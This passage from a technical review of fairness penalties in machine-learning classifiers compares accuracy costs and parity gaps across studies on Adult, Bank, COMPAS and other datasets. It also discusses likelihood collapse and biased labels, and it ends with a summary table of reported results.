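Comparing a penalty with a simple random method exposes such cases. The random method follows the unconstrained network's decision for a random share of people and predicts a low income for the rest. Its parity gap and its advantage in accuracy over a constant prediction both shrink in proportion to that share. Applied to Liu and colleagues' unconstrained network on Adult, it would reduce the gap from 16.5 points to 1.3 at an accuracy of 76%. Their penalty did much better, reaching the same gap at 82.4%. On Bank, the random method would match DiffDP's gap of 3.4 points at an accuracy of about 89.3%, which is so close to DiffDP's 90% that Bank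 is a weak test.

A network can also lose many correct positive decisions with little change in accuracy. On Adult, DiffDP lowered the accuracy of Cano Córdoba's network by 2 points, but its F1 score fell from 66% to 54%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model finds. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that the network found about 58% of high earners without the penalty and 40% with it. On Bank, F1 fell from 57% to 40%, but this drop is less reliable because F1 had a standard deviation of 11 points in Han and colleagues' unconstrained runs.

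The second problem is a collapse in likelihood, which Bendekgey and Sudderth observed with the signed penalty on CelebA and, in a milder form, on Adult. Accuracy counts every error once, however confident the model was. Suppose a penalty drives the logits to −500 for 10 people out of 1,000, all with positive labels. Accuracy falls by at most 1 percentage point, but the average logarithmic loss rises by about 5. A model that gives everybody a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69.

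AUC is not much help here because it depends only on the order of the scores. If these 10 people rank last, the AUC is the same whether their logits are −20 or −500. Liu and colleagues measure performance by accuracy and AUC. Cano Córdoba adds F1 and average precision, and average precision also depends only on order. None of these four measures would reliably detect the collapse. The absolute penalties in these studies cannot diverge as the signed penalty does, but a developer who needs the probabilities themselves, for example to set loan prices, should still check the likelihood.

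### When the labels are biased

All these drops in accuracy are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the labels are biased against one group, the calculation can overstate the drop caused by a fairness penalty, or even show a drop when the model's true accuracy has improved.

In the loan example, suppose 60 people in each group would have repaid, and the clerks' only mistake was to refuse 30 of the 60 with z = 1. A model that approves exactly the 120 people who would have repaid disagrees with 30 of the 200 labels, so its measured accuracy is 85%. A model that copies the clerks has a measured accuracy of 100% but is wrong about 30 people. A penalty that moves the model from copying the clerks to approving those 120 people therefore lowers measured accuracy by 15 points while raising true accuracy by 15 points.

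But someone has to show that the labels are biased. If only 30 applicants with z = 1 would have repaid, the clerks were right, and a model that approves 60 people from each group makes 30 bad loans. The 15-point loss of accuracy is then real. The recorded decisions are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which is true. A lender could find out by making loans to a random sample of refused applicants and recording who repays. Having other clerks judge the same files without knowing the applicants' group would be cheaper, but it would miss any bias in the files.

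The argument is stronger for COMPAS than for Adult. Adult's labels record what people earned, so a model that mispredicts women's lower pay is wrong about income, even though that pay may be unjust. COMPAS's labels depend on which new offences the authorities learned of, so heavier policing of one group could make its members appear more likely to reoffend.

Han and colleagues acknowledge the problem and try to reduce it by reporting AUC and average precision as well as accuracy. This helps little because all three measures use the same labels.

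When some training labels are wrong, a parity penalty does not necessarily recover the lost accuracy. *FR-Train* flipped the labels of 10% of the training set, all in the group with z = 1, and evaluated the models on clean labels. On Adult, plain logistic regression was then 81.9% accurate, and the version with Zafar and colleagues' penalty was 80.1% accurate. On COMPAS, the figures were 63.1% and 61.2%. However, *FR-Train* chose the flips to reduce accuracy as much as possible, and prejudiced people assigning labels would produce a different pattern of errors.

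### Reported costs and remaining gaps

The table covers covariance penalties and equivalent penalties on a difference in means. It omits Google's production tests because they were reported without accuracy figures. Cost is the drop in accuracy in percentage points, so a negative cost means accuracy rose. Gaps are parity gaps in percentage points unless marked otherwise, with the unconstrained model's value in brackets. "FPR" and "FNR" are gaps in false positive and false negative rates, and "ratio" is the lower rate of positive decisions divided by the higher. An asterisk marks figures read from a plot.

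| Study | Model | Data, attribute | Penalty | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression | Adult, sex | Covariance constraint | up to 6* | near 0* (18) |
| Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression using the attribute | Adult, sex | Covariance constraint | 0.7 | 9 (18) |
| Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression using the attribute | Bank, age | Covariance constraint | 0.3 | 1 (19) |
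| Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression using the attribute | COMPAS, race | Covariance over errors | 1.0 | FPR 2 (18), FNR 3 (29) |
| Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression using the attribute | Stop-and-frisk, race | Covariance over errors | 2.5 | FPR 7 (27), FNR 7 (12) |
| Zafar and colleagues | Logistic regression | Stop-and-frisk, race | Covariance over errors | 10.9 | FPR 5 (27), FNR 4 (12) |
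| *FR-Train* | Logistic regression | Adult, sex | Covariance penalty | 2.1 | ratio 0.83 (0.33) |
| *FR-Train* | Logistic regression | COMPAS, sex | Covariance penalty | −0.8 | ratio 0.78 (0.47) |
| Lohaus and colleagues | Linear kernel classifier | CelebA, sex | Covariance constraint | 0 | 21 (25) |
| Yao and colleagues | Linear classifier | Adult | Linear penalty | 2.8 | 6.0 (18.2) |
| Yao and colleagues | Linear classifier | Bank | Linear penalty | 1.8 | 3.7 (19.2) |
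| Yao and colleagues | Linear classifier | COMPAS | Linear penalty | 3.0 | 3.9 (28.1) |
| Barker and colleagues | Network using the attribute | Adult, sex | Covariance on probability | 1.1 | ratio 0.84 (0.33) |
| Barker and colleagues | Network using the attribute | COMPAS, race | Covariance on probability | 0.3 | ratio 0.89 (0.67) |
| Liu and colleagues | Network | Adult, sex | Difference in means | 3.2 | 1.3 (16.5) |
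| Liu and colleagues | Network | Adult, race | Difference in means | 0.8 | 2.5 (13.5) |
| Liu and colleagues | Network | COMPAS, sex | Difference in means | 2.7 | 5.8 (13.2) |
| Liu and colleagues | Network | COMPAS, race | Difference in means | 2.0 | 8.7 (17.2) |
| Liu and colleagues | Network | ACS-I, sex | Difference in means | 0.7 | 1.0 (10.3) |
| Liu and colleagues | Network | ACS-I, race | Difference in means | 0.0 | 0.6 (10.1) |
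| Cano Córdoba | Network using the attribute | Adult, sex | DiffDP | 2 | 0.2 (16) |
| Cano Córdoba | Network using the attribute | Bank, age | DiffDP | 1 | 3.4 (11) |
| Cano Córdoba | Network using the attribute | COMPAS, race | DiffDP | 0 | 9.1 (14) |
| Cano Córdoba | Network using the attribute | German Credit, age | DiffDP | 3 | 0.5 (14) |
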